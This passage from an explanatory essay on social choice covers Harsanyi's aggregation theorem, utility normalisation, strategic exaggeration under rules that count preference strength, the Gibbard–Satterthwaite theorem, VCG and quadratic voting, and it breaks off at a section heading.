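If we set *V*(neither) to 0, then *V*(both) = *V*(only Ann) + *V*(only Bob), so the value of helping both people is the sum of the values of helping each. If Ann is indifferent between a smaller gift and a 70% chance of the full one, then by the third premise, the smaller gift is worth 70% as much to the group.

A person who cares about equality may object to this. The first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equal, and the second always leaves one of them with nothing, so that person might prefer the first even though neither Ann nor Bob does. They would then have to reject the third premise for gambles, though they could still accept it for outcomes that are certain. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise instead. If only Ann or Bob can have something, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it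 to Ann, even if giving it to Bob would be just as good. A group whose preferences meet the four conditions can't prefer the coin toss.

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to find the weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give the condition for the weights to be unique once everyone's utility scale is fixed: for each person, there must be two gambles between which only that person has a preference. But if we double all of Ann's utilities, her weight halves and the group's ranking stays the same. Sen objected that the weights therefore have no meaning apart from the utilities they multiply. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) treats this as one of his main objections to reading the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. In the example of 100 people, Harsanyi's premises allow equal weights, under which B wins, but they also allow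 a half weight for each of the ten, under which A wins.

Harsanyi also asked what a rational person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the example, this person has a 60% chance of preferring A by 10 points and a 10% chance of preferring B by 70. The expected gains are 6 points from A and 7 from B, so the person chooses B. This method gives everyone equal weight, but the person must already know how being one of the sixty compares with being one of the ten.

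Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities from gambles may not measure welfare at all. Suppose welfare has its own scale, and a person's utility in gambles is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. Harsanyi's sum then favours the equal outcome, although total welfare is the same in both, so it becomes a form of prioritarianism instead of utilitarianism.

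Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that welfare has a precise quantity of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with her analogy of boxes in a warehouse. We can see which of two boxes is bigger by trying to fit them through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume until we choose one. If Greaves is right, "cares seven times as much" also has no exact meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. That matters in the example of 100 people, where B wins only because seven is slightly more than six.

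### Giving everyone the same scale

Normalisation supplies the missing unit by rescaling everyone's utilities in the same way. The simplest method, equal range, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, as in the table for Ann and Bob. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up the rescaled utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to drop the part of the fourth condition that prevents the group's ranking from responding to strength of preference.

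Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one premise to Harsanyi's. The premise is that the group should be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They measure the strength of a preference by the largest chance of a favourite outcome that a person would give up to satisfy it. Ann would give up as much as a 70% chance of the pool, with the car park otherwise, to be sure of the library, so her preference for the library over the car park has a strength of 0.7. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing people this way is a normative choice. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for welfare, whether or not they do.

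When there are only two options, equal range makes relative utilitarianism the same as majority rule. Everyone who isn't indifferent gives one option 1 and the other 0, so their gaps are all the same size. In the example of 100 people, the gaps of 10 and 70 both become 1, and A wins by 60 to 10.

With three or more options, strength of preference can affect the result, but so can the recipe for rescaling utilities. Equal variance rescales each person's utilities so that their average squared distance from that person's mean is the same for everyone. Sen mentioned a third recipe, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. He used it to argue that there is no special reason to consider equal range fair.

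Suppose 52 people want the pool and think the library and the car park equally bad. Another 48 want the car park, like the pool least and put the library exactly halfway between. Under equal range, both groups have a gap of 1 between the pool and the car park. The variance is 2/9 for each of the 52 but only 1/6 for each of the 48, because the library sits in the middle of their scale. Equalising the variances means multiplying the utilities of the 48 by about 1.15, which changes the winner from the pool to the car park.

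| Recipe | Pool | Library | Car park | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 52 | 24 | 48 | Pool |
| Equal variance | 52 | 28 | 55 | Car park |
| Worst option 0, utilities add up to 1 | 52 | 16 | 32 | Pool |

Under equal variance, the outcome depends on how the 48 rate the library, even though the library has no chance of winning. If they thought it as bad as the pool, both groups would have the same variance and the pool would win by 52 to 48.

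Equal range has a similar weakness. Suppose someone adds a bus depot to the list. The 52 think it is as far below the car park as the car park is below the pool, and the 48 think it is as bad as the pool. The depot is now at the bottom of everyone's scale, so the 52 have a gap of only ½ between the pool and the car park. The car park gets 26 points from them and 48 from its own supporters, and beats the pool by 74 to 52. A proposal that nobody wants has changed the result, and whoever controls the list of options can exploit this. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that no normalisation avoids this problem while also respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator.

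Normalising over all the decisions a person might face works better than normalising one decision at a time. If everyone's utilities span 100 points over a lifetime of decisions, the ten people in the original example keep their gap of 70, the sixty keep their gap of 10, and B wins again. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which is mainly about how one person should weigh rival moral theories, recommends this broader approach. Normalising each decision separately can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also means that no decision can count as mattering more to one person than to another. The paper acknowledges that the broader approach is much harder to use, because it requires knowing where an option stands among all the options a person could ever face.

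The paper favours equal variance because of a principle it calls "equal say", under which everyone should have the same influence overall. The principle might describe how strongly people really feel, or it might be a fair compromise that deliberately ignores real differences, for instance to keep a utility monster from deciding everything. It could also be a convention for cases where there is no fact about who cares more.

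Equal range is implausible as a description of how strongly people prefer things. If one person's options range from tea to coffee and another's from a meal to hunger, it assigns both a gap of 1 between best and worst. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a related doubt about whether scaling everyone from worst to best is morally attractive, since someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Equal range is easier to defend as a fair way to give everyone an equal say, but it then limits how much a strong wish can count, much as giving everyone one vote does.

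### Practical measures

Organisations that want to know how much people care usually use ratings, money, effort or trade-offs between issues, each of which measures something else along with strength of preference. They rarely offer people gambles.

**Rating scales.** It is easy to ask people to rate options from 0 to 100, but they use the numbers differently. One person may give 90 to any decent option, while another never goes above 80. Even for the same person, a step from 50 to 60 may not mean as much as one from 90 to 100. Describing points on the scale can help, for example by saying that 0 means "I would have to move away" and 50 means "I would hardly notice", but only if people understand the descriptions in the same way.

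The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed comparing options by their median grade, which avoids adding grades up. The grades still need a common meaning, and the median ignores how far above or below it the other grades are. In the example of 100 people, A has a median rating of 55 and B has 45. A wins, and would still win if the ten lowered their rating of A from 15 to 0.

**Willingness to pay.** Unlike ratings, money is measured in the same unit for everyone, and people who spend it have to give something up. But a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose the sixty are rich and would each pay $50 per point of preference, while the ten are poor and would each pay $5. The sixty would offer 60 × 10 × $50 = $30,000 for A, and the ten would offer 10 × 70 × $5 = $3,500 for B. The sixty would outbid the ten by more than eight to one, even though the ten care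 more in total.

One could correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollars. But choosing the weights requires knowing how much an extra dollar is worth to a poor person compared with a rich one, which is itself an interpersonal comparison. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. In the earlier park example, supporters valued the park at $1,000,000 and opponents would lose $22,000, so the benefits exceed the costs unless a dollar is worth more than about 45 times as much to the opponents as to the supporters.

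People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. A woman with $500 in savings can't offer more than that to keep her home from demolition, but she might refuse $50,000 to leave it. The amount she would pay mostly reflects her savings. Asking what she would accept avoids that limit, but gives her a reason to name a very high price. Despite these problems, researchers have used willingness to pay to collect preferences about language models' answers.

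**Time and effort.** Time is more evenly distributed than money, since everyone has 24 hours in a day, but it is easier for some people to spare. An evening at a council meeting is pleasant for some retired people and nearly impossible for a single parent on a night shift. People who expect to lose may also stay at home, even when the decision matters enormously to them.

A person who queues for an hour to sign a petition shows only that signing was worth at least an hour to them, and they may have been willing to wait for five. The time spent queuing also produces nothing, whereas a payment goes to somebody.

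**Trade-offs across issues.** A group could instead give everyone 100 points to divide among several decisions. Someone who puts 70 points on the park and 10 on parking fees shows that the park matters more to her. Rich people get no more points than poor people. The fixed total normalises preferences over the whole list of issues, so a person who feels strongly about everything has no more influence than one who is fairly relaxed about everything.

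The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose Ann cares most about a hospital and a little about the park. If both are listed, she might give 90 points to the hospital and 10 to the park. If someone removes the hospital, she may give all 100 to the park, although she doesn't care about it any more than before.

Health economists use trade-offs to measure how bad illnesses are. They may ask how many years with an illness would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is two, a year with the illness gets a value of ½. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this calculation assumes a person's welfare adds up over the years. Health economists may also ask how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match one person receiving a large one. This method assumes that welfare adds up across people, so it can't independently support the sum rule.

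### Are comparisons only value judgements?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote in 1938. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction could be justified on ethical grounds but not by evidence. Many economists turned to a narrower test, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes everyone better off. This test doesn't settle the choice between A and B in the example of 100 people, because each option is worse for somebody.

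Harsanyi thought that Robbins and his followers had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you can make a reasonable guess about which of your friends would enjoy it most. Harsanyi argued that people's tastes differ because of things like their genes, education and experience. If we knew these causes and the psychological laws that connect them to utility, we could work out how much a given person would enjoy the concert. We know little about those laws, so we will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but the possibility of error doesn't make our judgements meaningless. Harsanyi did allow that we may be unable to judge some cases. If a group claims to get great pleasure from a very obscure kind of abstract art, outsiders may have no way to tell whether its members are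 deceiving themselves.

This assumes that two people with the same psychology, in the same circumstances, would feel the same. Robbins could reply that no experiment can test that assumption, since nobody can feel both people's pleasure. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand other people's minds at all without comparing them with our own. On that view, someone who believes Bob when he says he is in pain has already accepted the kind of inference Robbins rejects.

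Sen's proposal to look at what people have and are able to do, instead of how satisfied they feel, avoids much of Robbins's doubt about evidence, because outsiders can observe things such as health and income. But these things don't measure how strongly someone cares about a particular decision, since a person can be in poor health and care little about it, or be rich and care desperately. The group must also still decide how much health is worth how much income, which observation can't settle.

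One can also agree with Robbins that comparisons are value judgements and make them anyway. Harsanyi argued that someone who chooses rationally and impartially for a group must act as if comparing people's utilities, whatever the evidence. In the example, anyone who uses a weighted sum and picks A is treating a point from the ten as worth less than 0.86 of a point from the sixty, and anyone who picks B is treating it as worth more. A group that refuses to compare still has to choose between A and B. Who should make the value judgement is still an open question, and people in the group may disagree about the judgement itself. If the sixty think a point from the ten is worth half of one of their own, and the ten think it is worth double, they need a way to combine these opinions before they can add up the points.

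## How a small group can exploit a rule that rewards strong wishes

Even if a group agrees that a point of utility counts the same whoever gets it, and adopts the sum rule, it has to find out how much each person cares. If it asks them, they have a reason to exaggerate.

### The arithmetic of exaggeration

Suppose that in the example of 100 people, B's ten supporters each value A at 30 and B at 70, so their true gap is 40 instead of 70. If everyone answers honestly, A wins by 600 to 400. If the ten instead rate A at 0 and B at 100, B wins by 1,000 to 600. Each of the ten gains 40 points and each of A's sixty supporters loses 10, so true welfare falls by 200.

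Not all of the ten need to exaggerate. If four do and the other six answer honestly, B gets 400 + 240 = 640 points, which is enough. Seven exaggerators could win without any other support, since their 700 points exceed A's 600. More generally, on a scale of length *R*, *k* people who exaggerate as much as possible defeat *m* honest people with a gap of *w* when

*kR* > *mw*.

If each majority voter rates one option above the other by a tenth of the scale, a minority that exaggerates its preference to the full scale can win with slightly more than a tenth as many voters. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) gives an extreme case in which 98 of 99 voters rate A one point above B, and the last gives A 0 and B 100. B wins by two points, and nobody can tell from the ballots whether the last voter's preference is really that strong or exaggerated.

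Darlington also simulated a more realistic election. He spread 999 voters along a political spectrum in a bell curve, put candidate A exactly in the middle and candidate B a little to one side, and had voters give lower ratings to candidates further from them. A was closer to 551 voters and B to 448. Yet B won on average ratings once nine of B's supporters switched to extreme ratings. Nine were enough because the candidates were so close together that honest voters rated them almost the same. On Darlington's scale, where honest ratings ran from about 6.7 to 10, A led by only about 26 points in total before anyone exaggerated, and each exaggerator took about 3 points off that lead. Comparing median ratings instead of averages helped only slightly, since fourteen exaggerators were then enough.

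The number of exaggerators needed also depends on how much weight the rule gives to strength. If the rule adds up the square roots of the gaps, 19 people claiming a gap of 100 are needed to defeat the sixty. If it adds up the squares, one such person is enough.

### When everyone exaggerates

A's supporters can exaggerate too. If all seventy people with a preference claim a gap of 100, A wins by 6,000 to 1,000. Everyone who cares now has the same influence, so the sum rule becomes majority rule. Darlington expects this to happen in practice. Once A's supporters see that B won although more people preferred A, they will suspect the other side of exaggerating and do the same at the next election.

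A small group doesn't need a plan or any information about the other voters to exploit a rule that rewards strong wishes. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, studied rules that add up ratings, possibly giving some people more weight than others. They showed that anyone with no more than half of the total weight can move their favourite option to the top of the scale and their least favourite to the bottom without ending up worse off, whatever the others report. Sometimes this makes the person better off.

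Kikuchi and Koriyama found a similar problem among groups, such as states or parties, that each divide a number of votes between two options. Each group does best by giving all its votes to one option, as most US states do in presidential elections. But if every group does this, all of them are worse off than they would be under some other arrangement.

If everyone exaggerates, liars lose their advantage, but so do people who truly care more. In the original example, where the ten had a true gap of 70, B won on honest ratings, but A wins if everyone exaggerates.

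A small group can therefore exploit the sum rule only if its members exaggerate much more than the majority does. If all ten of B's supporters claim a gap of 100, five of A's sixty supporters can restore A's lead by doing the same. A's total is then 5 × 100 + 55 × 10 = 1,050, against 10 × 100 = 1,000 for B.

### Why one side may exaggerate more than the other

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. When a group gets the policy it wants, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. In a large group, one person's share of the benefit is usually small, so hardly anyone finds it worthwhile to act. In a small group with a lot at stake, one member may gain enough to make it worthwhile to do all the work alone.

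Suppose one person could decide the matter by running a campaign, at a personal loss equivalent to 30 points. Any of B's ten supporters would run it, since B's victory is worth 40 points to each of them. None of A's sixty supporters would, because A's victory is worth only 10 points to each, even though together they have 600 points at stake. *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation* notes that organised groups can mobilise people who care about a particular issue, give politicians information and help fund campaigns.

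Olson's argument applies better to lobbying than to filling in a ballot, because rating an option 100 takes no more effort than rating it 10. An organisation can still give its side an advantage by explaining how the ratings are counted and reminding supporters to use both ends of the scale.

The sides may also differ in honesty. Darlington suggests that voters will be more willing to exaggerate if they fear that honest voting would leave their candidate in second place, or if the candidate has promised them something valuable, such as a tax break. People with more at stake also have more reason to lie. Suppose everyone dislikes lying as much as losing 2 points, and each person thinks they have a 10% chance of changing the result. Each of the sixty can expect to gain only 1 point by exaggerating, so they answer honestly, while each of the ten can expect to gain 4 points and exaggerates.

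Unequal turnout can produce the same result even when nobody lies. Majority rule ignores strength of preference, and higher turnout among people who care more can make up for that. The sum rule already counts strength, so the same difference in turnout makes strength count twice. Suppose 10% of the sixty and 40% of the ten take part, and all answer honestly. A gets 6 × 10 = 60 points and B gets 4 × 40 = 160, so B wins. If everyone had voted, A would have won by 600 to 400.

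### Intense minorities in American politics

American elections don't count strength of preference directly, but candidates may respond to it. The political scientist Seth Hill (2022) argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that politicians sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be more certain of winning its votes. Someone who barely cares about an issue will probably choose between candidates for other reasons.

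In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022), Hill models an election in which two voters favour a policy and one opposes it. A voter who cares mildly has 1 unit at stake, and a voter who cares intensely has more than 2. Candidates know which side each voter is on but not how much they care, and they can't rely on what voters tell them. Before the candidates choose their platforms, voters can show how much they care by making a sacrifice, such as volunteering or giving money. If only the opponent does this, a candidate who wants as many votes as possible will oppose the policy. Hill finds that such sacrifices can increase total welfare when the minority's preference is strong enough.

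In the chapter *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (2022), Hill describes two cases that seem to fit. In the early 2000s, majorities of Americans supported federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but policy remained restrictive for most of the decade. After the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities supported new gun regulations, and Congress passed none. Hill concludes that an intense minority appears to have shown how strongly it opposed the regulations through political action that took effort or money.

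These cases are good evidence that a majority can lose even when it is clear what most people want, but weaker evidence about why. The opponents of gun regulation may have cared more in total, or they may have been better organised. In their review of *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) doubt that anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict when a majority will lose, rather than explain it afterwards. They also point to political institutions as an explanation, since congressional districts reflect national opinion imperfectly. In his *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* (2023), Hill stresses that politicians side with the majority when the minority is too small or doesn't care enough.

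Goidel and colleagues also ask what to conclude about people who cannot afford to send a costly signal. In 2017 Seattle began giving residents publicly funded vouchers to donate to candidates in city elections, a change Hill examines in *Opening Avenues of Costly Action* (2022). Vouchers allow people without spare money to donate, but a donation that costs the donor nothing is weaker evidence that the donor cares.

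### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

One might hope to design a voting rule that nobody can manipulate. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that this is impossible in most cases. Their theorem covers rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, then one of two things must be true:

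- The rule has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- In some situation, someone can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Moulin's example of the Borda count shows how voters can gain by submitting a false ranking. Fifteen of the 26 voters rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, yet *b* beats *a* by 37 points to 30. If seven of the fifteen falsely put *b* last, *b* drops to 30 points and ties with *a*. If an eighth does the same, *a* wins.

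Rated ballots don't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's result covers any procedure in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. A dominant strategy is an action that is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever other people do. Gibbard showed that if a procedure has three or more possible outcomes and doesn't use chance, it can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy only by having a dictator. As Vlek explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a dictator here is someone who can bring about any possible outcome by choosing the right action.

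Voters who rate options have no dominant strategy, because the best rating to give an option depends on which contest is close. Suppose Ann's true ratings are 100 for a pool, 70 for a library and 0 for a car park. If the close contest is between the pool and the library, she should rate the library 0 to help the pool. If it is between the library and the car park, she should rate the library 100 to help it beat the car park.

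A group can remove the incentive to lie by leaving part of the decision to chance, but the available rules are unattractive. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples: drawing one ballot at random and choosing that voter's favourite, or drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. He proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings without ties is a random mixture of rules in which either only one person's ballot matters or only two options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule never picks one that everyone ranks below another, it must pick a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite.

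Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended the result to procedures with other kinds of ballot, including ratings, as long as each person has a finite number of possible actions. Drawing a ballot at random gives a minority some chance of winning, but it doesn't reward strength of preference. If the group draws again whenever it draws an indifferent person's ballot, B's ten supporters have a one in seven chance of winning, whether their gap is 1 or 100.

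Having a rule rank all the options instead of picking a single winner does little to stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumed that people prefer a group ranking that disagrees with their own on fewer pairs of options. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats voters equally and always follows unanimous preferences. The same is true with four options if the number of voters is a multiple of four. Lederer found the proof with a computer search and checked it with a proof assistant.

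### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show that someone could gain by lying in at least one possible situation. But such situations may be rare, people may not notice them, and a successful lie may do little harm.

The theorems also assume that people could have any preferences, so they may not apply when preferences are restricted. Suppose three people choosing a park budget want $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite. If they choose the median, $20,000, the person who wants $60,000 gains nothing by asking for $1 million. If they choose the average, that person could bring the budget closer to $60,000 by asking for more. But the median doesn't reflect how much people care about getting their favourite budget. Rules that charge people money are another exception, which the next section covers.

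Majority rule between two options avoids the problem, since nobody can do better than vote for the option they prefer. Some other rules for two options, such as requiring a two-thirds majority, are also strategyproof.

However, if people don't have to pay for influence, a strategyproof rule for two options can't respond to how large a gap they report. Suppose that, with everyone else's ballots fixed, a person who prefers A would get A by reporting a gap of 80 and B by reporting a gap of 20. Someone whose true gap was 20 would then report 80. The same reasoning applies if reporting a larger gap only increases the chance of A. Under the sum rule with two options, everyone's dominant strategy is to exaggerate as much as possible.

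Kikuchi and Koriyama reached a similar conclusion with a weaker requirement. They required only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given that person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. They also required efficiency, meaning that no other rule would raise someone's expected payoff without lowering anyone else's. Without payments, only a dictatorship meets both requirements, even with two options.

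Kikuchi and Koriyama first prove that every efficient rule chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. They then prove that under any such rule without a dictator, at least one person can gain by exaggerating. Their result assumes every combination of utilities is possible but allows people's preferences to be correlated. Majority rule meets the honesty requirement but is inefficient because it ignores how much people care.

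### Gaining influence without exaggerating

A small group can exploit a rule that rewards strong preferences by having its members exaggerate their preferences, strengthening their actual preferences, registering the same people more than once, or influencing how issues are combined. The table shows how each method could make B win in the example where A leads by 600 to 400.

| Method | What B's supporters do | Result | Would honest ratings prevent it? |
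|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | All ten claim a gap of 100 | B wins by 1,000 to 600 | Yes |
| Cultivating a stronger preference | All ten come to have a true gap of 70 | B wins by 700 to 600 | No |
| Multiplying identities | Six of the ten register twice | B wins by 640 to 600 | No |
| Bundling issues | They attach a popular playground to B | B wins by 700 to 600 | No |

**Cultivating a stronger preference.** People can make themselves care more by joining a movement, listening to speeches or making the issue part of their identity. Leaders can encourage this to win. Nobody has lied, so even a perfect measurement of everyone's feelings would still favour B. Dworkin's example of expensive tastes, discussed earlier, raises the question of whether the ten deserve to win.

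Cultivating a stronger preference is riskier than exaggerating one, because people who really do want something more will be more disappointed if they lose. If both sides work themselves up until every gap is 100, A still wins, but each of B's ten supporters now loses 100 points instead of 40. An AI that could read people's minds would stop them from exaggerating, but it would also give them more reason to cultivate stronger preferences, since that would be one of the few ways left to influence the result.

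**Multiplying identities.** If six of the ten register twice, B's side submits sixteen ratings, each with a gap of 40. Every rating accurately describes the person who gave it, so the group would have to check identities, not strength of preference, to find the problem. Majority rule has the same weakness, but B's supporters would need 51 extra registrations to outvote the sixty. Under the sum rule, one person who also exaggerates can defeat the sixty with seven accounts. The next section covers the problems that split identities cause for some payment rules.

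Whoever writes the proposals can change the result by bundling issues. Suppose the thirty indifferent people would each gain 10 points from a new playground, and the others don't care about it. If the choice is between A without a playground and B with one, B's total rises from 400 to 700, so B wins. A with a playground would have been the best plan, at 900 points, but it was not on the ballot. Majority rule can fail in the same way. If everyone valued the playground at 15 points, even the sixty would vote for B with a playground over A without one.

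Adding options can also change the result even when everyone votes honestly. Darlington points out that under the Borda count, a party could encourage little-known candidates with similar views to run alongside its own. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. With only these two candidates, A wins by 60 points to 40. Now add C and D, who resemble B but are less experienced. The 60 rank the candidates A, B, C, D, and the 40 rank them B, C, D, A. B then wins by 240 points to 180.

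### How much exaggeration matters in practice

Exaggeration may do limited harm, because a bounded scale restricts how much anyone can exaggerate. If *k* people each have a true gap of *S* on a scale of length *R*, they can add at most *k*(*R* − *S*) points to their side. In the example this is 10 × 60 = 600 points, so the ten can overturn A's lead of 200. If each of the sixty had a gap of 20, A would lead by 800 and the ten could not win by exaggerating. The welfare lost through exaggeration is always less than *k*(*R* − *S*), so a very small group can't reduce average welfare by much in a single decision, though the losses could add up if it exaggerated every time.

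Strategic voting can increase welfare. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, review simulations by Lehtinen in which all voters act strategically but have imperfect information about the others. Someone who slightly prefers one candidate has less reason to vote strategically than someone who strongly prefers one, so strategic voting partly reveals how strong people's preferences are. When each voter could vote for only one candidate, strategic voting raised the chance of electing the candidate with the most total utility from about 35% to as much as 95%. It made little difference under approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like.

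Strategic voting can do more harm when only one side does it. Ianovski and colleagues describe work by Chen and Yang on open primaries, in which supporters of one party can help choose the other party's candidate. Welfare was lowest when only these outsiders voted strategically, because they tried to get an extreme candidate chosen. Welfare was highest when everyone voted strategically, because the party's own supporters responded by choosing someone more moderate.

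Ianovski and colleagues simulated elections in which one well-informed voter could manipulate the result. Welfare fell in most cases, but the loss under the Borda count was moderate. Lu and colleagues simulated a group of manipulators using data from an Irish election and found that the group never reduced the other voters' welfare by more than 5%. Both studies used rankings, which limit how far a false ballot can depart from the truth. A voter who ranks two candidates next to each other can move them only a few places apart, but a voter who rates them one point apart can claim a gap of 100 points.

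Experiments with people are less useful for estimating how often voters would exaggerate their ratings. Bassi ran laboratory elections with five voters and four candidates, and paid participants according to who won. One of the voting methods was approval voting, which works like a rating scale with only two grades, so participants could not choose how much to exaggerate. During the 2012 French presidential election, Baujard and colleagues asked voters to grade the candidates on several scales, including one from 0 to 20. Those grades did not affect who became president, so voters had little to gain by exaggerating them.

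The sum rule is easiest to exploit when the majority is honest, because the majority's answers then do little to offset a few exaggerated ones. Even good evidence that most people answer honestly would therefore not be very reassuring. In the example, if 57 of A's sixty supporters (95%) answered honestly and the other three claimed a gap of 100, A would get 870 points. B's ten supporters could still win with 1,000 points if each claimed a gap of 100.

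## Making people pay for the strength they claim

Under the sum rule, claiming a gap of 100 is as easy as claiming a gap of 10. Economists have proposed several rules that make people give up money or influence over other decisions when they make large claims, so that only people who care a great deal will want to make them. Charging money gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because people predictably prefer to pay less.

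### Paying for the loss to others

The best-known of these rules is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), named after three economists who published versions of it between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much money getting their preferred option is worth to them, and the option with the larger total wins. A person pays only if their report changes the result, and pays the amount by which everyone else, taken together, preferred the losing option (Weyl 2015, *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*).

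Suppose four neighbours report the following values. B wins by $70 to $50.

| Person | Prefers | Claim | Result without this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | B | $40 | A wins by $50 to $30 | $20 |
| Dan | B | $30 | A wins by $50 to $40 | $10 |
| Bob | A | $30 | B wins by $70 to $20 | $0 |
| Carol | A | $20 | B wins by $70 to $30 | $0 |

The other three people's reports determine how much Dan would pay, and his own claim affects only whether he pays it. If he claims $100 instead of $30, he still pays $10. If he claims less than $10 to avoid paying, he loses an outcome worth $30 to him. If B is worth only $5 to him, claiming $30 makes him pay $10 for it, while an honest report lets A win. He therefore can't do better than tell the truth, whatever the others report.

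This protection fails if two people cooperate. Suppose Ann and Dan each claim $60. Without Ann, B would still win by $60 to $50, and the same is true without Dan, so neither pays anything. This would work even if B were worth only $1 to each of them.

Collusion also works in larger groups. In the example of 100 people, suppose each point is worth a dollar and B's ten supporters each have a true gap of 40, so that A should win by 600 to 400. If two of the ten each claim $300, B's total rises to $920. Removing either claim alone would still leave B with $620, more than A's $600, so B wins and nobody pays. One person with two accounts could do the same. Limiting claims to $100 would help a little, but six colluders could still win without paying.

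Weyl considers this perhaps the most severe defect of VCG, but there are others. People must have enough cash to back up their claims. The group also has to destroy the money it collects, because people who expected a refund might change their reports to increase it. The waste can be larger than the benefit. If B has nine supporters with a gap of $70 each, it wins $630 to $600. Without any one of the nine, A would have won $600 to $560, so each of them pays $40. The group destroys $360 to get an outcome $30 better than the one majority rule would have chosen.

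### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes for either option at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Unlike VCG, it can return the money, because each person can receive an equal share of what the others paid, and their own purchase doesn't affect the size of that share.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why the price should be a square. Consider someone who would gain *S* dollars if their side won and who thinks that each extra vote raises its chance of winning by *p*. An extra vote is worth *pS* to this person. Someone who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* for each further vote, since that is the slope of *v*². They keep buying until the cost of a little more equals its value:

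2*v* = *pS*, so *v* = *pS*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the original example, where the ten have a gap of 70, suppose everyone thinks an extra vote has a 2% chance of changing the result and can buy fractions of a vote. Each of the ten buys 0.7 votes for 49 cents, and each of the sixty buys 0.1 votes for one cent. B wins by 7 votes to 6, the same ratio as the groups' total gaps of 700 and 600.

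No other power gives this result. If *v* votes cost *v*³, people buy votes in proportion to the square root of *S*. If they cost *v* to the power 1.5, people buy in proportion to *S*². These two rules reproduce the sums of square roots and squares compared earlier. As the price gets closer to a fixed amount per vote, the person who cares most increasingly dominates. As the price rises more steeply, the outcome approaches majority rule because everyone buys about one vote.

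### What Lalley and Weyl proved

People don't really all have the same chance of changing the result, so the derivation is only a rough argument. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that quadratic voting nevertheless becomes efficient as the number of voters grows. Their inefficiency measure is 0 if the group always chooses the option with the larger total value and 1 if it never does, and they showed that it approaches 0. Their model assumes that:

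- There are two options.
- People's values come independently from the same distribution, which has upper and lower limits and which everyone knows.
- Each person knows only their own value.
- Everyone buys the number of votes that maximises their own expected gain in money, without colluding.
- The outcome changes smoothly, not abruptly, when the vote is almost tied.

When the average value is zero, so that neither side has an advantage in advance, everyone buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their value. When one side is likely to win, a typical vote has little chance of mattering, so most people buy very few. One determined opponent can then cheaply buy more votes than everyone else combined. In equilibrium, ordinary voters buy just enough votes that doing this is worthwhile only for someone at the very end of the range of values. The chance that the electorate contains such an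 "extremist" falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters.

There is some evidence that quadratic voting works without these ideal conditions. Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work on smaller electorates, where the loss rarely exceeded a few percentage points. They also report that participants in early experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to their values, although not exactly as the theory predicts.

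### If the two sides judge their chances differently

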